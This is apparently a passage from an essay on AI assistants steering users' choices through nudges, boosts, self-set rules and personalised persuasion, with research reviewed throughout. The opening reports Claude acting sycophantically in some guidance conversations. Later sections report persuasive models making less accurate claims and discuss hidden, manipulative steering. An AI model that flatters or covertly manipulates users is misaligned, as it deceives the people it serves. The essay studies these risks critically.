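A Socratic assistant also has to be willing to disagree. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked its assistant, Claude, for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, for instance by giving in when challenged or praising weak ideas. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

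### Rules that users set for themselves

Users can also nudge themselves. Herzog and Hertwig call this self-nudging and count it as a boost, because people learn how defaults, position and small obstacles affect them and then rearrange their own surroundings. For example, an app called one sec lets users pick the apps they want to use less, then makes them wait a few seconds before each one opens. After six weeks, users opened the chosen apps 57% less often and reported being more satisfied with their use of social media.

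The user who orders takeaway could put the same pause in front of the delivery app. By Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test, the pause looks like a nudge, since the old habit would probably return without it. But the user would still know how to set one up. They also choose what it targets, so nobody else has to guess what they really want.

With advance authorisation, the user sets a rule and the assistant enforces it. The takeaway user might say in the morning, "After nine, make me wait ten minutes before you show me any restaurants." *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design for AI in augmented reality, includes a similar feature, a calendar that highlights the user's recovery weeks and prompts them to confirm before they override planned rest days. Users can always override the system, and its support fades as they become more skilled. Because *Self++* is a design, it does not provide evidence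 that people would take the rest days.

Governments and employers rarely have this kind of consent. The new employees in the pension example never asked to be enrolled, and could only opt out afterwards. An exception is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme by Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi, in which employees agree in advance to save more out of future pay rises. It relies on present bias and inertia as much as automatic enrolment does, but the employees choose to join.

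Consent largely answers Hausman and Welch's objection that shaping a choice imposes one person's will on another, because the will being imposed is the user's own. But consent covers only what the user agreed to. A user who says "help me eat better" hasn't agreed to have lists secretly reordered, let alone to be told made-up facts about the neighbours.

### "Ignore what I told you this morning"

Suppose the user sets the rule at breakfast, and at ten at night types "ignore what I told you this morning". If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, the rule is useless, because it fails at the moment the user made it for. But if the assistant never gives way, the user can't change their mind, and when tired is bound by a rule they set when rested and fed.

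One compromise is for cancellations to take effect the next day, which lets the user act on a lasting change of mind but not on a passing urge. In the original example, takeaway was worth +1.2 to the user at ten but −1.2 when it was still in the future. At ten they would want the rule gone tonight but kept for tomorrow, so they wouldn't cancel. Now suppose they have found a better restaurant, and takeaway brings 9 units of pleasure instead of 6, with the later displeasure still at 8. With a beta of 0.6, tomorrow's takeaway is then worth 0.6 × (9 − 8) = +0.6, so they cancel.

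The rule does badly on evenings the user didn't foresee. In the earlier example of a hard day, keeping the user from ordering left them 2 units worse off. The user could allow for this by giving themselves, say, two exceptions a week. If they use both by Tuesday every week, the rule probably doesn't suit their life.

Consent to a rule should lapse as soon as something happens that the rule was never meant for, such as the oven breaking or a friend turning up hungry. Consent also weakens over time. Someone who set a rule in January and has forgotten it by June is no longer meaningfully directing their own behavior, so rules should expire unless the user renews them.

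If the user never said how they wanted the assistant to handle a change of mind, it should probably remind them of the rule once and then do as they ask. A wish stated that morning gives the assistant little authority to refuse an adult's dinner order. The answer also depends on how much the assistant controls. If it only declines to place the order, the user can still open the delivery app, but an assistant that runs their phone and bank account can enforce the rule much more strictly and would need much clearer consent.

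### Does relying on AI weaken people's skills?

McCord cites a school experiment as early evidence of the decline he fears. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when high school students were given AI help with maths and then lost it. The experiment ran in autumn 2023 at a large school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a standard chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some without AI.

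With the standard chatbot, students did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on the later exam, when nobody had it. The protected version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm to exam results. But its users did no better on the exam than students who had practised alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, so the safeguards did not amount to a boost. The students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so they might not have noticed a problem.

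*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter experiments with American adults. Participants worked on a series of problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give them the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

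| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment may partly reflect how participants were excluded. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing participants beforehand. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

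In the second experiment's AI group, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This difference may not show that a Socratic assistant would help, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who chose not to use it at all solved 89%, well above a control group that also worked without AI, so the people in these groups probably differed from the start. Liu and colleagues consider the value of a Socratic AI an open question, and doubt that such changes would do more than help "at the margins" while instant answers remain so tempting.

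### From fractions to personal choices

These experiments show that people can do worse without AI after relying on it for answers. They are weaker evidence about whether someone who lets an assistant plan dinner will become worse at running their life. Planning dinner has no single right answer, unlike a fraction problem, which people practise so that they can find the answer themselves. The user also gets feedback on dinner whoever chose it, from how it tastes and how well they sleep afterwards.

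The results on persistence may carry over better. People used to instant answers could find it more tiresome to think about whether to change jobs, just as some of Liu and colleagues' participants gave up on reading a passage. But the participants had used the AI for only a few minutes, took the test straight afterwards and had nothing to gain by trying. Some may have given up simply because they were annoyed that the AI was gone. A better experiment for this purpose would give people recommendations, questions or no help with everyday decisions for several months, then withdraw the help and measure how well they predict their own behaviour and how often they regret their choices.

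Real conversations provide some evidence about people handing over personal decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or lead them to make value judgments that weren't really theirs or act against their own values. The Decoder dates the conversations to a single week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

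BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. They were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude wrote the messages, with emojis and advice such as "wait 3-4 hours". Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

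Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. This is evidence against the idea that a company could train an assistant to strengthen people's judgment by following their ratings. Users may like having someone else decide, at least at the time. Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings could also reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

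They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next, and they didn't test anyone's skills. They also deny that losing a skill always means losing power. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't lost power in their sense. They think the loss matters only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, sense what they value, or act on their values. McCord could accept this and reply that choosing is one of those skills. They would then disagree about which choices exercise it, and there is little reason to think that picking a curry exercises it as much as deciding what to say to one's partner.

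### Who gets the benefit of a boost

A boost takes time and attention, and people have to want it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff answer that many boosts take only minutes, or at most a few hours. But an assistant could offer a lesson with every decision, and few people would want one on interest rates, sleep or the glycaemic index each time they made an everyday choice.

Present bias makes this worse, because a lesson takes effort now and brings benefits later. Suppose it takes 6 units of effort and brings benefits worth 8. Someone with a beta of 0.6 who could start now would value it at (0.6 × 8) − 6 = −1.2. They would put it off because of the same bias that makes it useful to them, although it would leave them 2 units better off. The assistant could get round this by asking on Saturday whether they would like the lesson on Sunday. On Saturday it would seem worth 0.6 × (8 − 6) = +1.2, though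 they would still have to turn up the next day.

Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that boosts could widen inequality, since people need the ability and motivation to use them, and those with less education may benefit less. Defaults, by contrast, work on people who do nothing. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026), which covers AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, is more encouraging. It concludes that an AI barred from giving answers and built around strategy and reflection can help students manage their own learning.

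Companies may also like boosts for the wrong reasons. Herzog and Hertwig cite credit card companies that promoted financial education in schools, which critics saw as a way to avoid regulation. A delivery company could likewise offer customers a course in self-control and keep sending them discounts at ten at night.

The evidence for boosts is also limited, despite their appeal. Herzog and Hertwig report that very few studies have followed people over the long term and few have shown effects outside the laboratory. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff do not claim that boosts would increase retirement savings more than nudges do.

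### Matching the help to the decision

Herzog and Hertwig offer a checklist of conditions that make nudging questionable. It includes uncertainty about people's goals, conflict between those goals, nudges that have to be hidden to work, and a private sector that can create harmful choice architecture. Any one condition is enough to raise doubts. That seems too strict, because private companies can create harmful choice architecture almost anywhere, so the checklist would cast doubt even on the pension default.

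The case for strengthening the user's judgment depends on whether the decision involves their values, how often it comes up, and whether they will ever have to make it without the assistant. A skill the user needs every week, or when facing a salesman, is worth some effort to learn, but few people need to be good at comparing electricity tariffs.

| Decision | Suitable help | Reason |
|---|---|---|
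| Making sense of a medical risk | Boost | The same skill applies to many risks, including those in advertisements |
| Whether to leave a job or a partner | Questions | The answer depends on what the user values, and they have to live with it |
| Dinner on a weeknight | A rule the user has set | It comes up too often for a lesson each time, and the user's own goals conflict |
| Joining a pension | Default with an easy way out | Many people never get round to it, and most gain by joining |
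| The cheapest of several identical electricity tariffs | Delegation | People agree on what counts as better, and little is lost if the skill fades |

These kinds of help can also work together. Herzog and Hertwig describe an experiment by Sanchayan Banerjee and colleagues with a hypothetical food delivery service. The researchers asked people whether they would pledge to eat a more sustainable diet, and then made the most environmentally friendly order the default. This combination had the largest effect on what people intended to order of all the interventions compared. An assistant could similarly ask the takeaway user in the morning what they want for dinner, and make that the default at ten that night.

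The right kind of help can also change over time. Someone who has just left home might want to compare electricity tariffs themselves once or twice, to learn roughly what a good one looks like, and then hand the job over to an assistant.

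## Whether personalisation makes steering stronger

Defenders of nudging stress that nudges are mild and easy to resist, but a nudge that everyone resisted would be useless. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) describes the idea that nudges should hit a "sweet spot", strong enough to be worth using and weak enough to resist.

An assistant that learned what works on each user might make its nudges stronger. Karen Yeung, who coined the word "hypernudge", thinks data-driven nudging is already "extraordinarily strong". Trials so far give her view only limited support, since personalising a message has usually added little to its effect. But few trials have tested the repeated, adaptive steering that worries her most.

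### Speed humps and satnavs

Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, even an ambulance. Google Maps responds to the individual driver. If a driver ignores its directions, it immediately gives new ones based on the car's current location and the traffic.

Yeung uses the word "hypernudge" for nudging that works like Google Maps. The system keeps changing what a person sees in response to what that person does, sends the data back to the company, and adjusts to trends among all its users. She calls such nudges "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent", but her article is a legal and political argument and doesn't measure their potency. Google Maps is also a doubtful example of strong influence, because drivers follow it to reach a place they chose and might not let it send them somewhere else.

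Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". Personalisation is not the new part, and it can be very simple. In one American programme, automated text messages reminded high school students to apply for financial aid. A short computer script told students who hadn't begun the form to start it and those who were halfway through to finish it. Mills doesn't count this as a hypernudge, because the messages changed only occasionally and responded to only one fact about the student.

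On this definition, a hypernudge is an arrangement of nudges, each of which may be weak, rather than a particularly strong kind of nudge. This makes it harder to say whether people can easily resist it. A speed hump has no further effect once a driver has taken it at full speed. As Mills puts it, the hump "does not chase the driver down the road". Similarly, people who decline to become organ donors don't get a follow-up request for just their kidneys. A satnav, however, keeps going until the driver complies or switches it off.

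An assistant could do the same to the takeaway user. If the user ignores the recipe at six, they get a comparison with the neighbours at eight and extra taps at ten. Each is easy to ignore, but the only way to stop them all might be to give up the assistant, along with its help with email and travel. Mills calls this loss the burden of avoidance.

Repetition can make weak nudges add up. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of getting the user to cook, and the assistant sends five in an evening. If the chances are independent, at least one message works on 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of evenings. But if any message would work on one evening in ten and none would work on the rest, sending five still works on only 10% of evenings. Five messages could also work less often than one if they annoy the user. So we can't work out how strong a hypernudge is from the strength of its parts alone.

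### Predict, try, observe, update

The feedback in a hypernudge comes from a loop. For the takeaway user, it might run like this:

- **Predict.** The assistant estimates how likely each of its messages is to get the user to cook tonight.
- **Try.** It sends one. This is usually the message with the highest estimate, but sometimes another, because the assistant can't learn about a message it never sends.
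- **Observe.** It records whether the user cooked or ordered.
- **Update.** It raises or lowers its estimate for that message, and starts from the new estimates the next evening.

Government nudge teams do something similar when they rethink their approach after a failed trial. An AI assistant does this much faster and can do it separately for each person.

The assistant still learns slowly about dinner, because it gets only one result a day. This user cooks on about 15% of evenings. Suppose one of the assistant's five messages would raise that to 25% and the others would have no effect. The assistant tries each message on ten evenings, then settles on the one with the best record. If the evenings are independent, it will choose the right message only 43% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. After thirty evenings with each message, which takes five months, it will be right 62%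 of the time.

An app that picks the next video can learn much more easily, since people watch or skip dozens in one sitting. An assistant could learn faster by using data from users who seem similar, which is one reason Yeung emphasises population-wide data. It could also count taps on the recipe instead of cooked dinners, though it would then learn what gets users to tap.

### How much matching could add

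Even if the loop learned perfectly, the gain from personalisation would have a limit. Suppose the case for cooking can be framed in five ways, and each framing raises the chance of cooking by 10 percentage points in a different fifth of users and has no effect on the rest.

If everyone gets the same framing, it works on a fifth of them, so the average gain is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 points. If the assistant always picks the framing that works on each user, the average gain is 10 points. If it picks correctly half the time, the average gain is 5 points. An assistant as accurate as the one in the previous example would gain 4.3 points after fifty evenings and 6.2 after five months.

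Perfect matching is therefore five times as strong as a single framing, which is the most that five framings allow unless some of them backfire. If none backfires, the framing that suits a person best can't move them more than all five effects added together. So the average effect of perfect matching across all users can't exceed the sum of the five framings' average effects, which is at most five times the largest of them.

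The example reaches this limit because each framing works on a separate group. The gain will usually be smaller. The table shows what happens if a framing also affects the people it doesn't suit. In every row, it still moves the people it does suit by 10 points.

| Effect on people the framing doesn't suit | Same framing for everyone | Right half the time | Always right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2 | 5 | 10 |
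| Raises cooking by 6 points | 6.8 | 8 | 10 |
| Lowers cooking by 3 points | −0.4 | 3.5 | 10 |

Personalisation adds little when one message works fairly well on everyone. Switching from a single framing to one matched to each user, with the match right half the time, gains 3 points in the first row but only 1.2 in the second. In the third row, where the wrong message does harm, an assistant that couldn't tell users apart would do better to send nothing.

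### How strong ordinary nudges are

The 2 points in the example were invented, and researchers disagree about the real figure. The largest recent meta-analysis, by Mertens and colleagues (2022), combined 447 results from 212 publications. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, which on an IQ test would be about six and a half points.

This average isn't corrected for publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined several models of how unfavourable results are left out of the literature, giving more weight to the models that fitted best. The average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11.

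The size of the drop depended on the type of nudge. The effect of nudges that give people information fell from 0.25 to zero, and the effect of those that help people carry out their intentions, such as reminders, fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The effect of nudges that change how options are structured, such as defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, though the range for the lower figure was 0 to 0.43. Most of what an assistant writes to a user is information or a reminder, so these results suggest that its messages may influence the user less than a default would, such as a grocery basket already filled and ready for approval.

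Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrected average depends on the assumption that the true effects of nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, about as many nudges must backfire as work. But 91% of the results in the data are positive, so the curve fits only if researchers left many negative results unpublished. The data would look much the same if few nudges backfired, most did very little and some did a lot.

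Replication Index estimates that the positive results reflect an average effect of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. This is evidence against the view that nudges never work. But the average leaves out the negative results, so a company can't use it to predict the effect of a new nudge without knowing in advance that the nudge will succeed.

Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) doubt that averaging such different studies makes sense. In *Meaningless Means #2*, they argue that such averages combine results that can't be compared and include studies that don't test the question. One of the largest effects in Mertens's data comes from a cafeteria where people ate more when they were served bigger portions. That result is unsurprising, and serving bigger portions isn't obviously a nudge.

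The most useful figures come from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which covers every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, published or not. There were 126 trials, involving 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in studies from academic journals, but by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. *RCTs to Scale* attributes about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. According to Dung, the average academic study had 484 participants and the average nudge unit trial about 10,000. Most of the remaining difference arose because the two groups of trials used different kinds of nudges.

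Later work on wider sets of interventions has also found small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 results from field studies of behaviour such as recycling and saving energy.

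| Analysis | What it covers | Average in published studies | After correction, or in government trials |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Maier and colleagues | Nudges | 0.43 SD | 0.04 SD |
| DellaVigna and Linos | Nudges | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Kaiser and colleagues | Incentives, nudges and boosts | 0.173 SD | 0.063 SD |
| Hardaker and colleagues | Environmental behaviour without incentives | 0.093 SD | 0.000 SD |

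The zero in the last row is less certain than it looks, because the data no longer favoured either answer when Hardaker and colleagues left out two of their correction methods. Their results for the 11 nudges in the sample were also inconclusive.

Comparisons with other people, like the one about the takeaway user's neighbours, seem no more powerful. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies of health behaviour and reports a small average effect, which disappeared after correction for publication bias.

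Automatic enrolment in pensions is a clear exception, because it greatly increases participation. But a pension default only has to work once. *Emotion Beyond Bias* distinguishes behaviour that continues by itself once chosen, such as joining a pension, from behaviour that people have to repeat against competing demands, such as cooking dinner. The paper predicts that this difference affects how well nudges work, but nobody has yet sorted the existing trials by this distinction to test the prediction.

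If a typical nudge achieves 1.4 points, then five perfectly matched framings could achieve at most 7, and matching that was right half the time could achieve 3.5. Even these figures rest on favourable assumptions. Most of the meta-analyses found a lot of variation between studies, but that doesn't show that personalisation would produce large gains. One nudge may be better than another for everybody, in which case an assistant should use the better one on everybody. Personalisation helps only if different people respond best to different nudges, and we can't learn whether they do from the average result of a trial.

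### Personalised persuasion

The largest test of personalised messages is about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models in a conversation meant to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after.

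The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and stated reasons for it. Others were trained on conversations accompanied by this information and facts such as age, gender and party. In the third method, a second model used the same details to choose between possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

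Other changes increased persuasion more than personalisation did. Models prompted to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in how far they moved opinions. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

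One of the training methods resembles the feedback loop. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, this model picked the most promising of at least 12 drafts. This added 2.32 points for two of Meta's open models, but only about 0.6 for models that their developers had already trained extensively. So using what had worked on thousands of other people helped some models much more than giving them a few facts about the person they were talking to.

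Even the unpersonalised models could adapt to people, because the average conversation lasted seven turns and a model could respond to whatever the participant had just said. The 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to that, not the full effect of adapting. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person.

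Earlier studies suggested that personalisation has a stronger effect. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's personality or political views. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that these messages influenced people more than generic ones, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 debate people online, and found it more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal details about the person it was debating.

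Combining studies hasn't settled whether personalisation makes steering stronger. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found models and humans about equally persuasive across 12 comparisons. But only one comparison involved personalisation, Salvi's, which had 300 participants.

### Personalised nudges and repeated advice

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, measured behaviour rather than opinions. They sent weekly messages to 233 students in Beijing dormitories for five weeks and tracked the students' electricity and hot water use through meter readings and shower bills. One group got a written report of its own use, a second got the same report as an image, and a third got the image plus suggestions that a language model had written for each student.

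The students with personalised suggestions used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room each day than those with written reports. As a share of their earlier use, they saved 18.3 percentage points more. They also seemed to save 9.8 percentage points more hot water, but this could have been due to chance. The image alone made no clear difference.

The electricity result is impressive, but it can't be credited to personalisation alone. The suggestions included an action, a description of when students might take it, and the savings in everyday terms, while the other groups got only figures about their use. A good generic tip, such as turning off the heater when you leave, might have saved just as much. Li and colleagues could have separated the effect of personalisation from the effect of the advice by sending some students suggestions written for somebody else. The electricity analysis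 was also small, with only 169 students.

For the takeaway user, this is the difference between "You ordered in five times this week" and "You have eggs and spinach, so you could make an omelette in ten minutes". The second message is personal, but it may work because it solves the problem of what to cook.

Akbulut and colleagues studied 992 people who talked with a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One version of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire that the participant had filled in, and a third had no information about the participant.

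As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. This happened equally with all three versions, so the researchers attribute it to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every participant had all five conversations, so the study had no comparison group without repeated exposure.

Personalisation initially made people less willing to take advice. After the first conversation, both personalised groups reported lower uptake than the group without personalisation, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, though the gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can feel intrusive if it seems to know you too soon. But on the first day the version with memory had nothing to remember and had only been told to personalise its answers, so those instructions may explain part of the initial drop.

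Some results do suggest that influence could grow stronger over time. The rate at which people revealed personal information rose faster with the chatbot that remembered them, which would give an assistant more information for modelling their biases. In a test on the last day, people were also somewhat more likely to accept that chatbot's plausible suggestions, but not its impossible ones. The researchers hadn't planned either comparison and didn't correct for the number of tests they ran, so both comparisons need repeating.

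### Why the results differ

These trials all tested something called personalisation, but they used different information and tried to change different things.

| Trial | What the system knew | What the researchers measured | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, demographics and politics | Political opinions | A short conversation | 0.43 points more persuasive |
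| Li and colleagues | Survey answers, energy use and earlier messages | Electricity and hot water use | Five weekly messages | 18.3 points more electricity saved, with practical advice included |
| Akbulut and colleagues | A questionnaire or earlier conversations | Closeness, disclosure and willingness to take advice | Five daily conversations | No closer, and less willing to take advice at first |

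None of these systems modelled their users' biases. An assistant that knows the takeaway user is 34 and votes Green still has little idea of what to say at ten at night. If it knew that they weigh tomorrow's costs at 60% of today's, it would have a reason to ask earlier. Demographic profiles could therefore easily fail where a bias profile would succeed. But an accurate bias profile is hard to get, since language models have struggled to predict an individual's biased choices.

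It also matters whether the aim is to change an opinion or an action. Moving a slider on a political question takes no effort, whereas cooking means half an hour of work when the user is tired. Li and colleagues cite a study in which talking to a chatbot strengthened people's intentions, but the gains had disappeared 45 days later. However, practical obstacles to an action differ from person to person, so personalised help may make more difference there. Facts about a political issue can persuade almost anyone, which resembles the second row of the matching table, where one message already works on most people.

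The number of contacts matters because the loop can't learn from one conversation. The clearest demonstration of what learning can do is a laboratory study by Amir Dezfouli and colleagues (2020), who trained a neural network to predict people's choices in simple games. They then trained a second system to exploit those predictions, and it steered new players towards choices the researchers had picked. It could respond to each player's moves during the game, much as a hypernudge would.

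This shows that a learned model of choices can be used to steer people, even if nobody has labelled their biases. But in some of the games, the system steered people by deciding when to reward them. An assistant that paid the takeaway user to cook would be changing their incentives, not nudging them. The players also made many quick choices in a row, which gave the system far more feedback than an assistant would get from a month of the user's dinner choices.

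### Whether weak steering does less harm

Personalised messages could still be worrying even if they turn out to be nearly as weak as ordinary ones. Dung, writing about nudging in general, argues that weak nudges are harder to justify than strong ones, because they bring smaller benefits while many of the objections to them remain about as serious. If it is wrong to influence people without telling them, for example, it is still wrong when the influence rarely works.

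Dung's argument implies that strong helpful nudges would be easier to justify than weak ones, contrary to what the appeal to mildness implies. If personalisation let an assistant make a helpful nudge five times as effective, the benefits would be five times as large, while some of the objections would stay the same.

That can only be part of the answer. Some objections do grow with the strength of the influence, since a user who almost always does what the assistant steers them towards has less control than one who usually ignores it. Dung also mainly discusses governments that nudge people for their own good. Stronger nudges do more harm when a delivery company uses the same techniques to sell more curry, or when an assistant designed to help has mistaken a preference for a bias.

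### The missing experiment

None of these trials measured each person's biases and then matched the steering to them, so none directly tests whether a bias model makes an assistant more influential. A trial that did could use people like the takeaway user, who want to cook more often and say so at the start. The researchers would first measure how strongly each person responds to immediate rewards, defaults, social comparisons and different framings. They would then divide people at random into four groups:

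- No steering.
- The single message that worked best in an earlier trial.
- Messages matched to the person's own biases.
- Messages matched to another participant's biases.

Comparing the third group with the second would show whether personalised messages work better than one good message sent to everyone. Comparing the third group with the fourth would show whether the matching itself matters, since both groups would get messages of the same quality. All the messages would need to contain the same amount of practical advice, to avoid the problem in the Beijing trial.

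Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose people cook on 15% of evenings without steering, 17% with the best single message and 20% with matched messages, as in the example where matching is right half the time. With one evening per person, reliably detecting the difference between 17% and 20% would take about 2,600 people in each group. Following people for months would reduce the number of people needed and give the assistant time to learn.

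The researchers should measure more than how many dinners people cook. They could ask people the next morning whether they were glad they had cooked, which would help to separate useful steering from pressure. They should also record how many people switch the assistant off, and how many say they wanted to but kept it on because they needed it for something else.

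## Whether users can notice, inspect and refuse the steering

Even a weak nudge is objectionable if its target cannot find out about it. Defenders of nudging usually reply that whoever designs a nudge should be willing to admit to it.

### The publicity test

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens. The cafeteria director passes this test if she can tell parents that she put the fruit first so that children would eat more of it. A director who sells the best spots to the supplier with the largest bribe fails it.

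An assistant's developer could apply the same test to how the assistant steers the user who plans to cook and then orders takeaway. The developer could easily say in public, "We list home cooking first for people who have told us they want to cook," but would find it harder to say, "We mention the neighbours to people who can't resist a comparison."

The test has two weaknesses. It is hypothetical, so a company that never has to defend its nudges can easily convince itself that it could. It also applies to a policy, which can sound fine even when nobody knows how it affects a particular person on a given occasion. Thaler and Sunstein recognize the second weakness. They object to a government using subliminal advertising for good causes, even if it announces the policy in advance, because nobody could monitor the advertisements.

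Bovens distinguished type transparency, where the government discloses that it uses a certain kind of nudge, from token transparency, where people can recognise each instance when they meet it. Announcing a subliminal campaign provides only type transparency. Bovens wanted people to be able to "unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so", but he didn't ask for a label on every nudge. A nudge is acceptable in this respect if a watchful person could spot it.

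### A shared counter and a private answer

A cafeteria meets that standard fairly easily because everyone in the queue sees the same counter. Everyone can benefit if just one parent compares it with last week's, or photographs it and complains.

A notice about a nudge may not tell people enough to judge it. In *Personalized transparency in digital nudging*, Calboli imagines a sign at the start of a cafeteria queue announcing that the manager has arranged things so that visitors choose healthy food. Visitors then know that there is a nudge and what it is for, but they may not realize that the nudge is the placement of the salad at eye level. Without knowing that, they can't judge whether it is any good. Moving the salad may be pointless if the chips are much cheaper, for instance, or the salad might be at eye level only because that suits the kitchen. Calboli concludes that if policymakers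 want to promote public scrutiny, they have to disclose exactly what they changed and why.

Calboli also notes that a physical counter puts the salad at eye level for everyone, while a website can give one citizen a default and another a message. An assistant can tailor its steering further. If its settings page says "I adapt my answers to help you reach your goals", that is type transparency, but the takeaway user at ten at night still sees only one answer. They can't see the answer they would have got without a bias model, or the one that the nurse got. If the assistant left out a restaurant, nothing in the text shows the omission. A user who does catch the assistant using a trick protects only themselves, and the system may record that the trick failed and try another.

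So a company could defend its policy in public while none of its users could recognise an instance of it. This is avoidable, because a conversation leaves a written record, unlike a cafeteria lunch, and the user can ask the assistant why it put the omelette first. If the assistant's explanation is true, a private answer could even be more open than a cafeteria counter.

### What people do when they learn about a default

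Bovens expected openness to weaken nudges. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* in 2015, using a form on which people say what medical care they would want if they were dying and could no longer speak for themselves. The participants were university alumni and newspaper readers, about 50 years old on average, and the forms were hypothetical. Some forms had boxes already ticked for treatments that prolong life, and others had boxes ticked for declining those treatments in favour of comfort.

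Half the participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form, and the rest learned afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked in advance. The table gives the share of answers that favoured comfort, averaged over five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes.

| Situation | After a comfort default | After a prolong-life default | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
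| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, warned beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The warning seems to have removed about two fifths of the effect. The remaining effect was statistically significant on average across the five treatments, but for only one of them individually. The defaults had no visible effect on answers to a broader question about overall goals, apparently because people already had firm preferences. More than three quarters chose comfort whichever form they received.

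The last row is the most troubling for AI assistants because it suggests that telling users about the steering afterwards may not undo its effect. These people had learned that a form had pushed them in a random direction, and they had a blank form on which to start again, but their answers still leaned toward the old default.

Later experiments, reviewed in Michaelsen's *Transparency and nudging* (2024), have mostly found that disclosure makes even less difference. In one of the more demanding experiments, the default was to give €8 of a €10 participation fee towards cutting carbon emissions. Telling people about the default's possible influence, its purpose or both made no clear difference to what they gave. Disclosing the nudges also made no difference in a field experiment on takeaway food. There are exceptions, including one study in which disclosure lowered the share of people who gave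 some of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

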